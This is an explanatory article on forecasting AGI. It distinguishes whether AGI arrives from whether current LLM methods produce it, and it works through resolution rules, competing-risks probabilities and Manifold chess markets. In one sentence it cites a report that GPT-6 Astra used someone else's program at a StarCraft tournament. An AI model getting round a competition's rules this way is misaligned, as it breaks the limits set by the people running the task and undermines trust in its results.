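# Forecasting whether AI will reach a target and whether current methods will get it there

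## The two questions and the terms they use

Forecasting AI progress means putting probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. People make these forecasts on public websites, in surveys and on betting markets. A common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some forecasts about AGI concern only whether it will exist by a given date, such as 2035. Others concern the method used to build it. The usual candidate is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

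An *outcome question* is about whether AI will reach a target by a given date, by any method, and a *route question* is about which method will get it there. Even if LLMs never become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is a long way off, though people often confuse the two questions and argue that it does.

### Doubting LLMs and still expecting AGI

Some people expect AI to reach human-level intelligence but don't think current methods will get it there. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" in an April 2026 talk, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI, but they would not have reached it yet.

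Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says he believes that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence (AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field), whatever developers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI to get there in "probably 5 to 25 years", a range he describes as a guess, and he won't rule out 2030. He bases this on how fast the field has moved before. By his count, five years separated the first LLMs in 2018 from GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning as a whole was a neglected field as recently as 2012.

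Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed a milder doubt. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him in January whether LLMs had reached their limits. Hassabis thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as learning after release, memory and long-term planning, but he still put it five to ten years away.

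AGI could arrive soon even if LLMs don't lead to it. One reader of Byrnes's post argued that the success of LLMs was the only reason to expect AGI soon, so everyone could relax if LLMs fizzled. Another replied that computing was becoming cheap enough for many groups to try many ideas, whether or not they involved LLMs. Training an AI with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (3 × 10²³ operations, on one rough estimate) cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. The second reader thought such reasons could justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years without counting on LLMs. That figure assumes that AGI takes roughly as much computation as a brain, which nobody has established. But even a fraction of 25% is well above the zero chance that the first reader's conclusion requires, and the blogger Scott Alexander reaches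 similar odds from the spacing of past breakthroughs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 5% chance to AGI arriving by 2036 through LLMs and a 25% chance to its arriving by then in some other way. Only one route can get there first, so the answer to the outcome question is the sum, 30%. If the forecaster then lowers the LLM figure to zero and changes nothing else, the answer drops to 25%. Conversely, someone may be confident that LLMs will eventually lead to AGI but give it a low chance of arriving by 2036, because they expect shortages of chips and electricity to delay it for decades.

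### How a forecasting question works

Before an opinion about AGI can be scored, someone has to write rules for settling a question as yes, no or void. These rules are called the *resolution criteria*. The *resolver*, which can be a person, a panel, a platform or a vote, applies them.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a good specimen. About 1,900 people have forecast on it, and in November 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. The date means little without the rules, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a market of its own. One system has to

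- pass for human in a two-hour chat, with images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware;
- score highly on a test of knowledge across many fields;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is even more demanding than that list. He means a system that can do everything the human mind has done, including devising a new theory of physics on the level of Einstein's, and that also has physical skill. Forecasters who say 2030 and a laboratory head who says five to ten years may therefore not disagree.

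The rules also require the system to be "unified", so nobody may simply combine a chat program, a robot controller and a coding program and enter them as one system. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or report on its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is a small *method clause*, a condition about how, by whom or with what tools AI must reach the target. So even a question that looks like a pure outcome question can depend partly on the route.

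Metaculus is a forecasting site where people enter probabilities instead of placing bets. The site publishes a median of the forecasts, weighted towards recent ones, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Only its administrators can resolve a public question, and they follow the written criteria wherever they can. If they can't tell what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but events have overturned one of the question's assumptions, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case. Metaculus also runs *conditional questions*, which count only if a stated condition comes true. For example, someone could ask for the chance of AGI by 2035 if some event happens, and again if it doesn't, and the site would annul the version whose condition wasn't met.

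Prediction markets get their probabilities from trading. According to Polymarket's *Resolution* page, a winning share pays one dollar and a losing share pays nothing. If YES shares sell for 30 cents, traders are in effect putting the chance at about 30%, and anyone who thinks it is higher has a reason to buy. The Information describes Polymarket and its rival Kalshi as the two biggest prediction markets. Manifold works similarly but uses play money called mana, which users can't convert into cash. Any user can open a market there, so it has questions about AI methods that no one else has written, though some of them have very few traders.

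Prediction markets differ in who decides the outcome. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and the market resolves in about two hours if nobody objects. A challenger has to match the bond. After a second challenge, Polymarket allows a day or two for debate, and then holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. The company can also add clarifications to the rules after trading has begun. When Manifold launched, the person who created a market decided how it resolved, using their own judgement, according to *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*. Manifold has guidance on when others may step in, for instance if the creator has gone inactive and the answer is obvious. The meaning of a loose phrase such as "current methods" could therefore be decided by a site's administrators, a large group of token holders or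 one hobbyist. This mattered when traders disagreed over markets on AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Forecasts that seem to be about the same event may not be. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. These are different events, because a company can announce AGI without having it or have it without announcing it. Even forecasts with identical rules may not be comparable. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has shown an expected year of 2036, which is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. A small chance of a very late date pulls the average well past the median.

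### The layers of current AI

A route question has to name the method it asks about, which is awkward because today's AI combines inventions from different decades. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, where Alexander makes the argument mentioned above, lays them out as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and longer reasoning in 2024.

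A **neural network** is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software sets the weights by showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. **Deep learning** is this procedure applied to networks with many layers, usually with a great deal of data and computing power. It is used in image recognition and game-playing programs as well as chatbots.

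The **transformer** is one design for a deep network. Its central part is self-attention, a mechanism that weighs how relevant other pieces of the input are to each piece. In a long sentence, self-attention can pass information from a noun at the start to a pronoun at the end. Recurrent networks, another design, process the input in sequence and carry a running summary forward.

An **LLM** today is usually a very large transformer trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. This further training turned text predictors into chatbots.

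Another part is **reinforcement learning on checkable tasks**. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. People who disagree about LLMs often disagree about this part in particular. Byrnes holds that nearly all the power of LLMs comes from imitating human writing, which would naturally limit them to about what people already know. A reader of his post objected that a strong model rewarded for correct answers could learn to solve problems that no human has solved, since a proof checker can check a proof that nobody has written before.

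**Longer reasoning at the time of use** means that the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers, so a hard question gets more computation than an easy one. This requires no change to the model's weights after release. **Tools and agent software**, which people in the field call scaffolding, are ordinary software around the model. They let it search the web, run code and keep notes, and they call it repeatedly until the job is done. Kantrowitz put to Hassabis a sceptic's complaint about this software, that an AI can look something up but won't remember what it learned. Hassabis agreed that no one had yet found a good way for the underlying model to keep changing as it works.

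### What "a new paradigm" can mean

A *paradigm* is a family of methods that share a basic way of building AI. The definition doesn't specify how broad the family is, so a new paradigm can mean a break at any of the layers above. Published questions differ considerably in where they place that break.

Barnett's question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, defines current methods broadly, as deep learning of any kind. In late 2024 the median of 267 Metaculus forecasters was 95% for yes, though the mean was nearer 85%, so a minority had serious doubts. Metaculus opened the question in June 2020 and will close it at the end of 2099, so a forecaster could answer 95% and expect AGI in 2090. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is narrower, covering a single network design, and its price has stood at 51%. The market is thin and uses play money, so the exact figure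 deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the 95% because the first AGI could easily use deep learning without being a transformer.

The wording of the transformer market shows how much work it takes to draw a line like this. A network that combines attention with other mechanisms counts as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between parts of the input, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. If outsiders can't find that out, whether the network counts depends on the developers' own description of the system.

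Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving AGI* allows separate models to handle images or sound, as long as the LLM does the deciding and problem-solving. Manifold's *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm* defines a new paradigm as any paradigm other than deep learning, so a successor to the transformer that still used deep learning would not count.

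The table takes four imaginary AGIs and reads the rules in the most natural way.

| The first AGI turns out to be | Deep learning? | Transformer? | Tweaked LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer LLM that goes on learning after release | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A model trained on text, with some other mechanism in place of attention | Yes | No | Arguable |
| A deep network trained on video to predict the effects of actions | Yes | Depends on its design | Probably not |
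| A brain-like learning algorithm unrelated to deep learning | No | No | No |

The third row is close to what LeCun wants to build. He calls it a world model, a system that predicts what state would follow from the present state of the world and an imagined action, and can therefore plan. Hassabis also thinks AGI will need world models, but he plans to merge them into Gemini, Google's existing family of models. He is sure that large models of the present kind will be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they are the whole of it. LeCun would replace LLMs with world models, while Hassabis would combine the two, so both could claim to have been right if world models work.

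The meaning of "LLM" also varies. Byrnes uses it to include images and sound, later training, tools and scaffolding, so his prediction that LLMs will fall short is a stronger claim than one about text predictors alone. One of his readers expected AGI to look like an LLM with "extra stuff stapled" to it, and another suggested calling such a system LLM++. Whether LLM++ counts as a current method depends on the definition the person asking has chosen, so a forecast about *current methods* needs a date and a list of permitted additions.

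### Who needs the distinction

Forecasters need to distinguish outcome questions from route questions so that they answer the one they were asked. A person who enters 10% on "Will LLMs reach AGI by 2030?" has not given a probability for AGI by 2030 by any method, though a newspaper may well report it that way. Resolvers need the distinction because a route question, unlike an outcome question, requires them to find out how a system works, and AI companies publish little about how they build their best models.

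People who choose alignment research have the most at stake. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it depends closely on a particular feature of current AI. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only while models reason in writing. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance picture a smooth path from LLMs to superintelligence. This is his impression, not a survey result, though he once scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for such research, before finding one that didn't depend on LLMs in some way. He says many of these researchers readily agree, when asked directly, that the methods might change, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

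## Four probabilities that "current methods will do it" can mean

A forecaster who gives current methods a 50% chance of getting to AGI could mean any of four things. They may think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and assume that current methods will produce it. They may mean the chance that current methods will get there before anything else does. They may be assuming that AGI arrives, and estimating the chance that developers will have built it with current methods. Or they may mean the chance that current methods would get there if nobody came up with anything better. Someone with a consistent view of the future will usually give a different probability for each.

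Suppose there are two routes to AGI, current methods and a new paradigm, and everyone agrees on the boundary between them. Let C be the date on which current methods alone would reach AGI, and N the date on which a new paradigm alone would. Either date can be "never". AGI arrives on date A, the earlier of the two, and T is the deadline.

| Name | What has to happen | Probability in symbols |
|---|---|---|
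| (1) Arrival | AGI arrives by the deadline, by any route | P(A ≤ T) |
| (2) Win | AGI arrives by the deadline and current methods get there first | P(C ≤ T and C < N) |
| (3) Credit | Current methods get there first, given that AGI arrives by the deadline | P(C < N, given A ≤ T) |
| (4) Solo | Current methods would get there by the deadline if no rival existed | P(C ≤ T) |

The arrival probability is the answer to an outcome question. The win and credit probabilities are answers to route questions, and the resolution criteria determine which one applies. The price of a market on whether LLMs will get to AGI first should be the win probability if the market resolves NO when the deadline passes without any AGI. If the market is instead voided when that happens, the price should be the credit probability, which is higher.

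The solo probability is for a world where nobody pursues alternatives to current methods. That world won't exist, but the probability is close to what people mean when they call current methods sufficient. With no deadline, it is the chance that current methods could ever reach AGI.

### A ten-year example

The numbers in this example are invented. Current methods suffice with probability 0.6, and if they do, they succeed at a rate of 0.15 a year. If they don't suffice, they never succeed. A new paradigm succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year either way. The deadline is ten years away.

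A rate of 0.15 a year means that, if success hasn't come yet, the chance of it in the next short period is 0.15 times the length of that period in years. At a constant rate r, the chance of no success in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. So even if current methods suffice, working alone they have a 22% chance, or e^(−1.5), of no success in ten years.

If current methods suffice, AGI can arrive by either route, and the two rates add up to 0.20 a year. The probability that it arrives within ten years is then 1 − e^(−2) = 0.8647. Current methods contribute 0.15 of the 0.20, so the probability that they produce AGI first is 0.75, and the probability that they do so within ten years is 0.75 × 0.8647 = 0.6485.

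If current methods don't suffice, only the new paradigm can succeed, and AGI arrives within ten years with probability 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935.

Weighting the two cases by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the four answers:

- Arrival is 0.6 × 0.8647 + 0.4 × 0.3935 = 0.6762, about 68%.
- Win is 0.6 × 0.6485 = 0.3891, about 39%.
- Credit is 0.3891 ÷ 0.6762 = 0.5754, about 58%.
- Solo is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) = 0.6 × 0.7769 = 0.4661, about 47%.

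To try other numbers, write s for the chance that current methods suffice, c for their rate if they do, and n for the new paradigm's rate:

- arrival = s(1 − e^(−(c+n)T)) + (1 − s)(1 − e^(−nT))
- win = s × c/(c+n) × (1 − e^(−(c+n)T))
- credit = win ÷ arrival
- solo = s(1 − e^(−cT))

Two people could argue over 39% and 58% even though they agree about everything that will happen. Solo is about 8 percentage points higher than win because in some futures the new paradigm arrives first, but current methods would still have met the deadline.

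If the new paradigm's rate doubles to 0.10 and nothing about current methods changes, arrival rises to 80%, win falls to 33% and credit falls to 41%, while solo stays at 47%. So a forecaster who lowers their odds on LLMs after a good result from a rival approach hasn't necessarily become more pessimistic about LLMs.

### Why early arrival favours current methods

The 58% is an average over ten years, and it hides a steady decline. Splitting the same example by arrival date gives:

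| AGI arrives in | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance that current methods win in that period | Current methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 2 | 24% | 15% | 63% |
| Years 2 to 10 | 44% | 24% | 55% |
| Years 10 to 20 | 17% | 5% | 32% |
| After year 20 | 16% | 1% | 5% |

The chance that AI reaches the target within the first two years is 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330 if current methods suffice and 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095 if they don't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.330 + 0.4 × 0.095 = 0.236. The chance that current methods reach it first in that period is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.330 = 0.148. So if the target is reached within two years, the probability that current methods got there first is 0.148 ÷ 0.236, or 63%.

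For years 10 to 20, the chance of arrival is e^(−2) − e^(−4) = 0.117 if current methods suffice, and e^(−0.5) − e^(−1) = 0.239 if they don't. Weighted by the probability of each case, these come to 0.070 and 0.095, which total 0.166 before rounding. Current methods are what reach the target in three quarters of the 0.070, or 0.053. So if AI reaches the target in those years, the chance that current methods got it there is 0.053 ÷ 0.166, or 32%.

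The decline comes entirely from the falling chance that current methods suffice. If they suffice, AGI arrives at a rate of 0.20 a year, against 0.05 if they don't, so the longer AGI takes, the less likely it is that they suffice. After ten years without AGI, that probability has fallen from 60% to 25%. In the cases where they do suffice, the chance that they are what produces AGI stays at three quarters, however long it takes.

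There is probably a second reason, which the example leaves out. Someone still has to invent a new paradigm, show that it works and build it at scale, so its rate would start near zero and rise. That would make early arrivals even more likely to come from current methods. But a forecaster who is certain that current methods will work, though only after decades of building chips and power plants, and who thinks a new idea could succeed at any moment, should expect the opposite pattern. The pattern matters to anyone planning research that is useful under only one paradigm, because a single credit figure may be wrong for the years they care about.

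### Competing risks

Medical statisticians study this sort of race under the name *competing risks*. A patient can die of heart disease or of cancer, and whichever comes first rules out the other. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces the subject to Bernoulli's attempts in 1760 to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from the risk of dying of other causes. Engineers use the same methods for machine parts that can fail in several ways. In each case the record contains only the time of the first event and its cause.

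*Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the two quantities doctors mostly use. The *cause-specific hazard* is the momentary rate at which one cause produces an event among patients who haven't yet had an event from any cause. The *cumulative incidence* is the chance that a given cause has produced an event by a given date, before any other cause did. The win probability is a cumulative incidence. In the ten-year example, the cause-specific hazard for current methods starts at 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 a year and falls to just under 0.04 by year ten, because if the target is still unreached by then, current methods probably don't suffice.

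The solo probability is much harder to estimate. It corresponds to how long patients would live if heart disease were the only thing that could kill them. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this can't be determined from records of deaths without an assumption about how the causes depend on each other. For any pattern of death dates and causes, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly, even if the true causes interact. That model and the true one can predict very different survival times in a world with only one cause. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the pattern is known perfectly.

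Tsiatis illustrated this with two invented diseases that interact. In one version of the example, 37% of animals would live past age ten if the first disease were the only risk. A statistician with perfect records who wrongly assumed the diseases were independent would calculate 14%. Researchers of the time often assumed independence and were encouraged when their model matched the data. Tsiatis pointed out that such a match does not confirm independence, since a model that assumes independence can always match the data.

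The same thing happens with the 39% in the ten-year example. Suppose many copies of the world ran forward, and someone wrote down in each one when AGI arrived and which route won. They would find that AGI had arrived by year ten in 68% of the copies, with current methods winning in 39% and the new paradigm in 29%. These counts are consistent with at least three stories about the 29%:

- Current methods would have missed the deadline in every one of those worlds. Solo is then 39%.
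- The routes are independent. Solo is then 47%.
- Current methods were always about to succeed when the new paradigm beat them to it. Solo is then 68%.

The two extremes are bounds that the statistician Peterson worked out, and Lindqvist gives their general form. Here, solo can't be lower than win, because if current methods win by the deadline, they would also have made it with no rival. Solo can't be higher than arrival, because if current methods would have made it alone, AGI arrives at least as early with a rival in the race.

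Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI. Lindqvist notes that machine parts that work separately can still have linked failure times because they share a load, an environment or a manufacturer. Routes to AGI likewise share chips, money and researchers. Cheaper chips would speed up both LLMs and the alternatives. A boom in LLMs could draw funding away from the alternatives, or it could help someone invent one if LLMs become good at research.

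AI companies may also turn to a new paradigm because LLMs have stalled. This would resemble Lindqvist's example of preventive maintenance, in which a crew replaces parts because they show signs of wear. The replaced parts are not a fair sample of all parts, and nobody finds out when they would have failed. Similarly, if companies switch because LLMs have stalled, LLMs were doing badly in most of the worlds where the new paradigm wins, and the true solo figure is below the 47% calculated by assuming independence.

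Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found a way around Tsiatis's result in some settings. They established conditions under which extra explanatory data about each case, such as a patient's age or income, make the hidden quantities recoverable for two common families of models. That requires many cases in different circumstances, and the arrival of the first AGI is a single case.

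### Scoring claims that LLMs "would have got there"

Suppose a new paradigm produces AGI in 2034, and a forecaster who had backed LLMs says LLMs would have produced it by 2036. Nobody can score this solo claim, because the new paradigm came first and we can't observe what LLMs would have done without it. The claim would have been right if LLMs had produced AGI first, by 2036, and wrong if 2036 had passed with no AGI of any kind.

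In the ten-year example, a rival route reaches AGI first and before the deadline 29% of the time. If the routes are independent, current methods would still have made the deadline in about 27% of those cases. If they are dependent, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who says afterward that LLMs were close to AGI is making an assumption about how the two routes are related, and the rival route's success doesn't test that assumption.

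Some statisticians would drop the question of whether LLMs would reach the target without any competitor. *Understanding competing risks* lists the standard objections to imagining a separate hidden date for each cause: researchers can't tell from the data how the dates depend on each other, nobody ever observes the dates, and it is disputed whether they help with the questions researchers started from. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* argues that when a trial ends before a patient has died, it makes sense to ask what would have happened in a longer trial, but that a death from another cause doesn't lend itself to the same kind of question. Similarly, "LLMs without any competitor" is a poorly specified world, because it leaves open whether the money and researchers that went to the competitor would have gone to LLMs or to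 something else.

Voiding a solo question whenever a rival wins first, to try to fix it, changes the question. In the example, no rival wins first in 71% of all futures, and current methods win in 39% of all futures. The right market price is therefore 39/71, or about 55%, even though the solo probability is 47%.

Separate questions for each route work better for smaller targets than for AGI, because the other routes can still be tested after one succeeds. If a new kind of system passes a mathematics test in March, an LLM can still pass it in October, and the question about LLMs can stay open until then. If a new kind of system reached AGI first, LLM research might continue, but researchers could use the AGI to help, and success with that help would be weak evidence of what LLMs could have achieved without it.

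### Multiplying down one route

Forecasters often break an event into steps and multiply the probabilities. This works if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If the steps describe only one of several routes to the event, the product underestimates the event's probability. In the ten-year example, the steps for current methods are that they suffice (0.6) and that they then succeed within ten years (0.78). The product is 47%, the solo probability. As an estimate of the chance of AGI, it is 21 points too low, because the new paradigm can succeed when current methods fail.

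A well-known forecast raised exactly this worry. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, arrived at 0.4%. Their target was demanding. By transformative AGI they meant, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work. They listed ten events, of which the first five were technical:

- someone invents the algorithms (60%);
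- someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans (40%);
- running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%);
- cheap, good robots exist in large numbers (60%);
- production of chips and electricity grows massively (46%).

These multiply to about 1.1%. The other five probabilities, which range from 70% to 95%, are the chances that the project is not derailed by regulation, delays caused by AI itself, wars, pandemics or depressions. They multiply to about 38%, and 38% of 1.1% is 0.4%.

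In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a reader objected that the steps are correlated. Low running costs and massive chip production tend to go together, the reader argued, so the joint probability is higher than the product. The reply was that the steps are massively correlated, but the forecast already accounts for this. The 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower. This reply is logically sound, because the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, however closely they are linked.

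This is hard in practice, though. Critics found that some of the later figures seemed to be based on today's world. The 70% for avoiding derailment by war was based largely on the risk of war over Taiwan, which currently makes most of the advanced chips, but a world that has massively expanded chip production would probably depend on Taiwan less. The reply conceded that the estimate of war risk might be too high for this reason. Another reader doubted the forecast's 10% chance of a depression within 20 years, since an economy in which AI already does a fifth of the work might not have depressions at the historical rate.

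The more damaging objection was that the method overlooked alternative routes, in which strength in one area makes up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms can compensate for scarce chips, and a cleverer AI can work with worse robots. A critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by multiplying the chances that each one is. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, the product is 1 in 32, about 3%. The right answer is 50%, because a high value can offset a low one. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the mistake is requiring every quantity to be above average.

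Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated some of this. They argued that their steps were generic and made no rigid assumptions about which algorithms or designs would succeed. They also asked critics to name the routes they had missed, and said that leaving out a step amounts to giving it a 100% chance. That last point holds only for steps the target requires. For example, if AGI could do nearly all jobs without learning faster than people do, a 40% chance of faster learning shouldn't reduce the total by 60%.

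The list has five ways for events to knock progress off course and none for events to push it forward, so one critic added three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world on track raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each 1% raises it to about 3%. The 5% figures are guesses. A push forward also has to do more than a setback, as the critic admitted, because under the original numbers most worlds miss 2043 by decades and those on track only just make it. Even so, the reply from the paper's side was that the forecast hadn't explicitly allowed for such scenarios and that including them was very reasonable.

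That exchange makes the 0.4% hard to defend as a probability of arrival, but a low number could still be reasonable given how strict the definition is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI was much more likely by 2043 without the conditions on cost and scale, and they gave AGI that meets those conditions a 41% chance of arriving by 2100.

### Checks on a set of forecasts

A forecaster can find many mistakes of this kind without knowing anything more about AI, by writing down all four probabilities and comparing them.

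- **Multiply arrival by credit.** The product must equal win. Someone who gives 68% for AGI within ten years and 80% for current methods getting the credit has put win at 54%, whether or not they would have said so.
- **Put a number on the other routes.** The win probabilities of all the routes must add up to arrival. If arrival is 47% and the win probability for current methods is also 47%, the forecaster has given every alternative a chance of zero.
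- **Compare solo with its limits.** It has to lie between win and arrival, and it can't exceed the chance that current methods would ever suffice.
- **Take current methods away.** In the example this lowers arrival from 68% to 39%. Subtracting the 39% win figure would leave only 29%, which is too low because the new paradigm would pick up some of the races that current methods had been winning. With small figures, such as 5% for LLMs and 25% for everything else, subtraction is nearly right.
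- **Try a later deadline.** Arrival, win and solo can't fall as the deadline moves back, but credit can. In the example, credit drops from 58% at ten years to 52% at twenty, which looks like a minor change and implies the 32% share for the second decade. A forecaster who said 40% at twenty years, with the same arrival figures, would be contradicting themselves. Arrival at twenty years is 84%, so win would be 34%, and current methods would be less likely to have won by year twenty than by year ten.
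- **Imagine ten years without AGI.** A forecaster who would still give current methods a 60% chance of sufficing, after expecting them to succeed quickly if they sufficed at all, should lower either the 60% or the speed.

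## Writing a forecasting question that names a method

A method clause is hard to write well, so an author should first check that the question needs one. A government that wants to know when AI will change the job market can leave out the method, because the effects hardly depend on which method is used. Other questions are pointless without a method clause. Chess programs have been able to beat world champions since the 1990s, so nobody needs a forecast of whether a computer can. The creator of Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* wanted to know whether a general intelligence not designed for chess can play at that level.

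A ban on outside programs is enough if the question's author only wants to stop a model from borrowing someone else's program. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this at a StarCraft tournament.

### The layer, the date and the additions

A method clause should name the feature of the technology that somebody's plans depend on. A company designing chips that speed up attention needs to know whether the best models will still be transformers. A researcher who monitors models' written reasoning needs to know whether future models will still reason in writing, whatever their design.

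Clauses about a single network design attract many borderline cases. Traders on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means state of the art) asked whether three newer designs counted, including Mamba, which carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. The creator of Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* tried to prevent this by describing the parts of a transformer and listing the modifications that still count. This is sensible, but the creator alone decides which model is the most capable, and the market has had only about ten traders.

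"Current" needs a date, because methods change while a question is open. The creator of the chess market wrote its main rules in March 2023, when companies did not yet sell models that reason at length before answering. In September 2025 the creator ruled that such models count. That was reasonable, but people who bet in 2023 could not have known about the ruling. The date should apply to methods, not products. "Models released by 1 January 2027" excludes every later model, whereas "training methods that developers had described publicly by 1 January 2027" includes a much larger model trained later in the same way.

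The question writer then has to decide how the question resolves if the system that reaches the target combines old methods with something new. It is easier to settle what the system contains, or which part of it makes the decisions, than whether the new part was necessary. A new part can be present in the first AGI without being essential, and the only way to find out is to build the same AGI without it. This is the solo probability again, which nobody can score. A Manifold market on whether transformers are the last technology needed for AGI has this problem, because it resolves NO if further breakthroughs were "essential", going by published research and what leading researchers say.

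### Two markets on one chess match

The chess market is about whether an LLM will beat a grandmaster rated 2,700 or higher by the end of 2028. Chess ratings rise and fall with players' results, and only a few dozen players have ever been rated that high at the same time. A second Manifold market has the same title and almost the same target but a different rule for what counts as an LLM.

The original market decides whether a program is an LLM by what people call it. Its creator said in 2023 that a program would count if its makers and the media called it an LLM, and that anything sold as a chess engine probably wouldn't. In January 2025 the creator added that the makers' label wasn't enough without recognition from reputable outlets such as The Verge. Nobody has to inspect a model under this rule, which helps when companies keep their designs secret. But words change their meaning. One trader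 feared that the market would become a bet on terminology, since a company might rename its reasoning models to make them sound new.

In the duplicate, whether a system counts depends on what it is made of. It has to be able to do something besides play chess, such as hold a conversation, and it can't use a chess engine that isn't an LLM, or even a calculator. Traders soon found cases that this seemingly tighter rule didn't cover, and the market gathered eleven clarifications in three days in June 2025. Several concern *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of the input to a few specialised parts of the network. Such a model would probably count if its developers trained the parts together and one happened to become good at chess, but a system that just switches to a separate chess model probably wouldn't.

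| | Original market | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it an LLM | The name that makers and the media use | Its parts, read broadly |
| Copies of the model working together | Yes, even to search through possible moves | Yes |
| A chess engine that the model writes itself | No | No |
| Software that blocks illegal moves | No specific ruling | Creator leans towards yes |
| Time limit | None | Creator was considering one |

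Allowing a model even a small aid can matter a great deal. One trader had Claude Opus 4.5 play 20 games against a chess engine set to a rating of 1,800, and reported that two ended in checkmate and the other 18 ended because Claude made an illegal move. Software that blocks illegal moves would have let those 18 games continue, so a forecaster needs to know whether the question's rules allow it.

Search causes a similar problem. Chess engines work partly by searching ahead through possible moves and replies. Under the original rules, an LLM is allowed to do the same by starting many copies of itself, each of which examines one line of play. But if the LLM writes a short program to do the search, the game doesn't count. This distinction fits the creator's aim of testing the model's own ability, but someone who sees only the moves can't tell which method the model used.

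Transformers trained only on chess are easier to classify. Some play at or near superhuman strength, but the duplicate excludes them because they can't hold a conversation. The original would probably exclude them too, because their makers designed them for chess and generally call them engines. One trader asked about a chess program built by hand into a transformer's weights. The original's ban on help from beyond "what is already in the weights" wouldn't cover such a program. Another trader answered that the model would still be excluded, because its makers would have created it specifically to play chess.

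In October 2026 researchers at Princeton built something close to this. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, which joins a small general-purpose language model to Leela, a transformer trained on chess. Leela processes the position, and added layers pass its internal signals into the language model, which recommends a move and explains it in English. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2,697 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model, reached 2,071 in the same test. Lichess ratings aren't the official ones that the markets use, so QUEEN isn't yet a candidate for beating a player rated 2,700, though a stronger version might be.

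The two markets would probably treat that stronger version differently. The duplicate excludes a hybrid whose chess part doesn't understand English, and Leela doesn't. Under the original rules, Leela is within the combined model's weights, which favours YES, but QUEEN's makers built it for chess, which favours NO. They call it a "chess-language model", so the naming rule doesn't settle it either. Bhaskar and colleagues found that QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 54% of positions that had at least five good moves. This is evidence that QUEEN does more than put Leela's choices into words, but neither market resolves on that basis.

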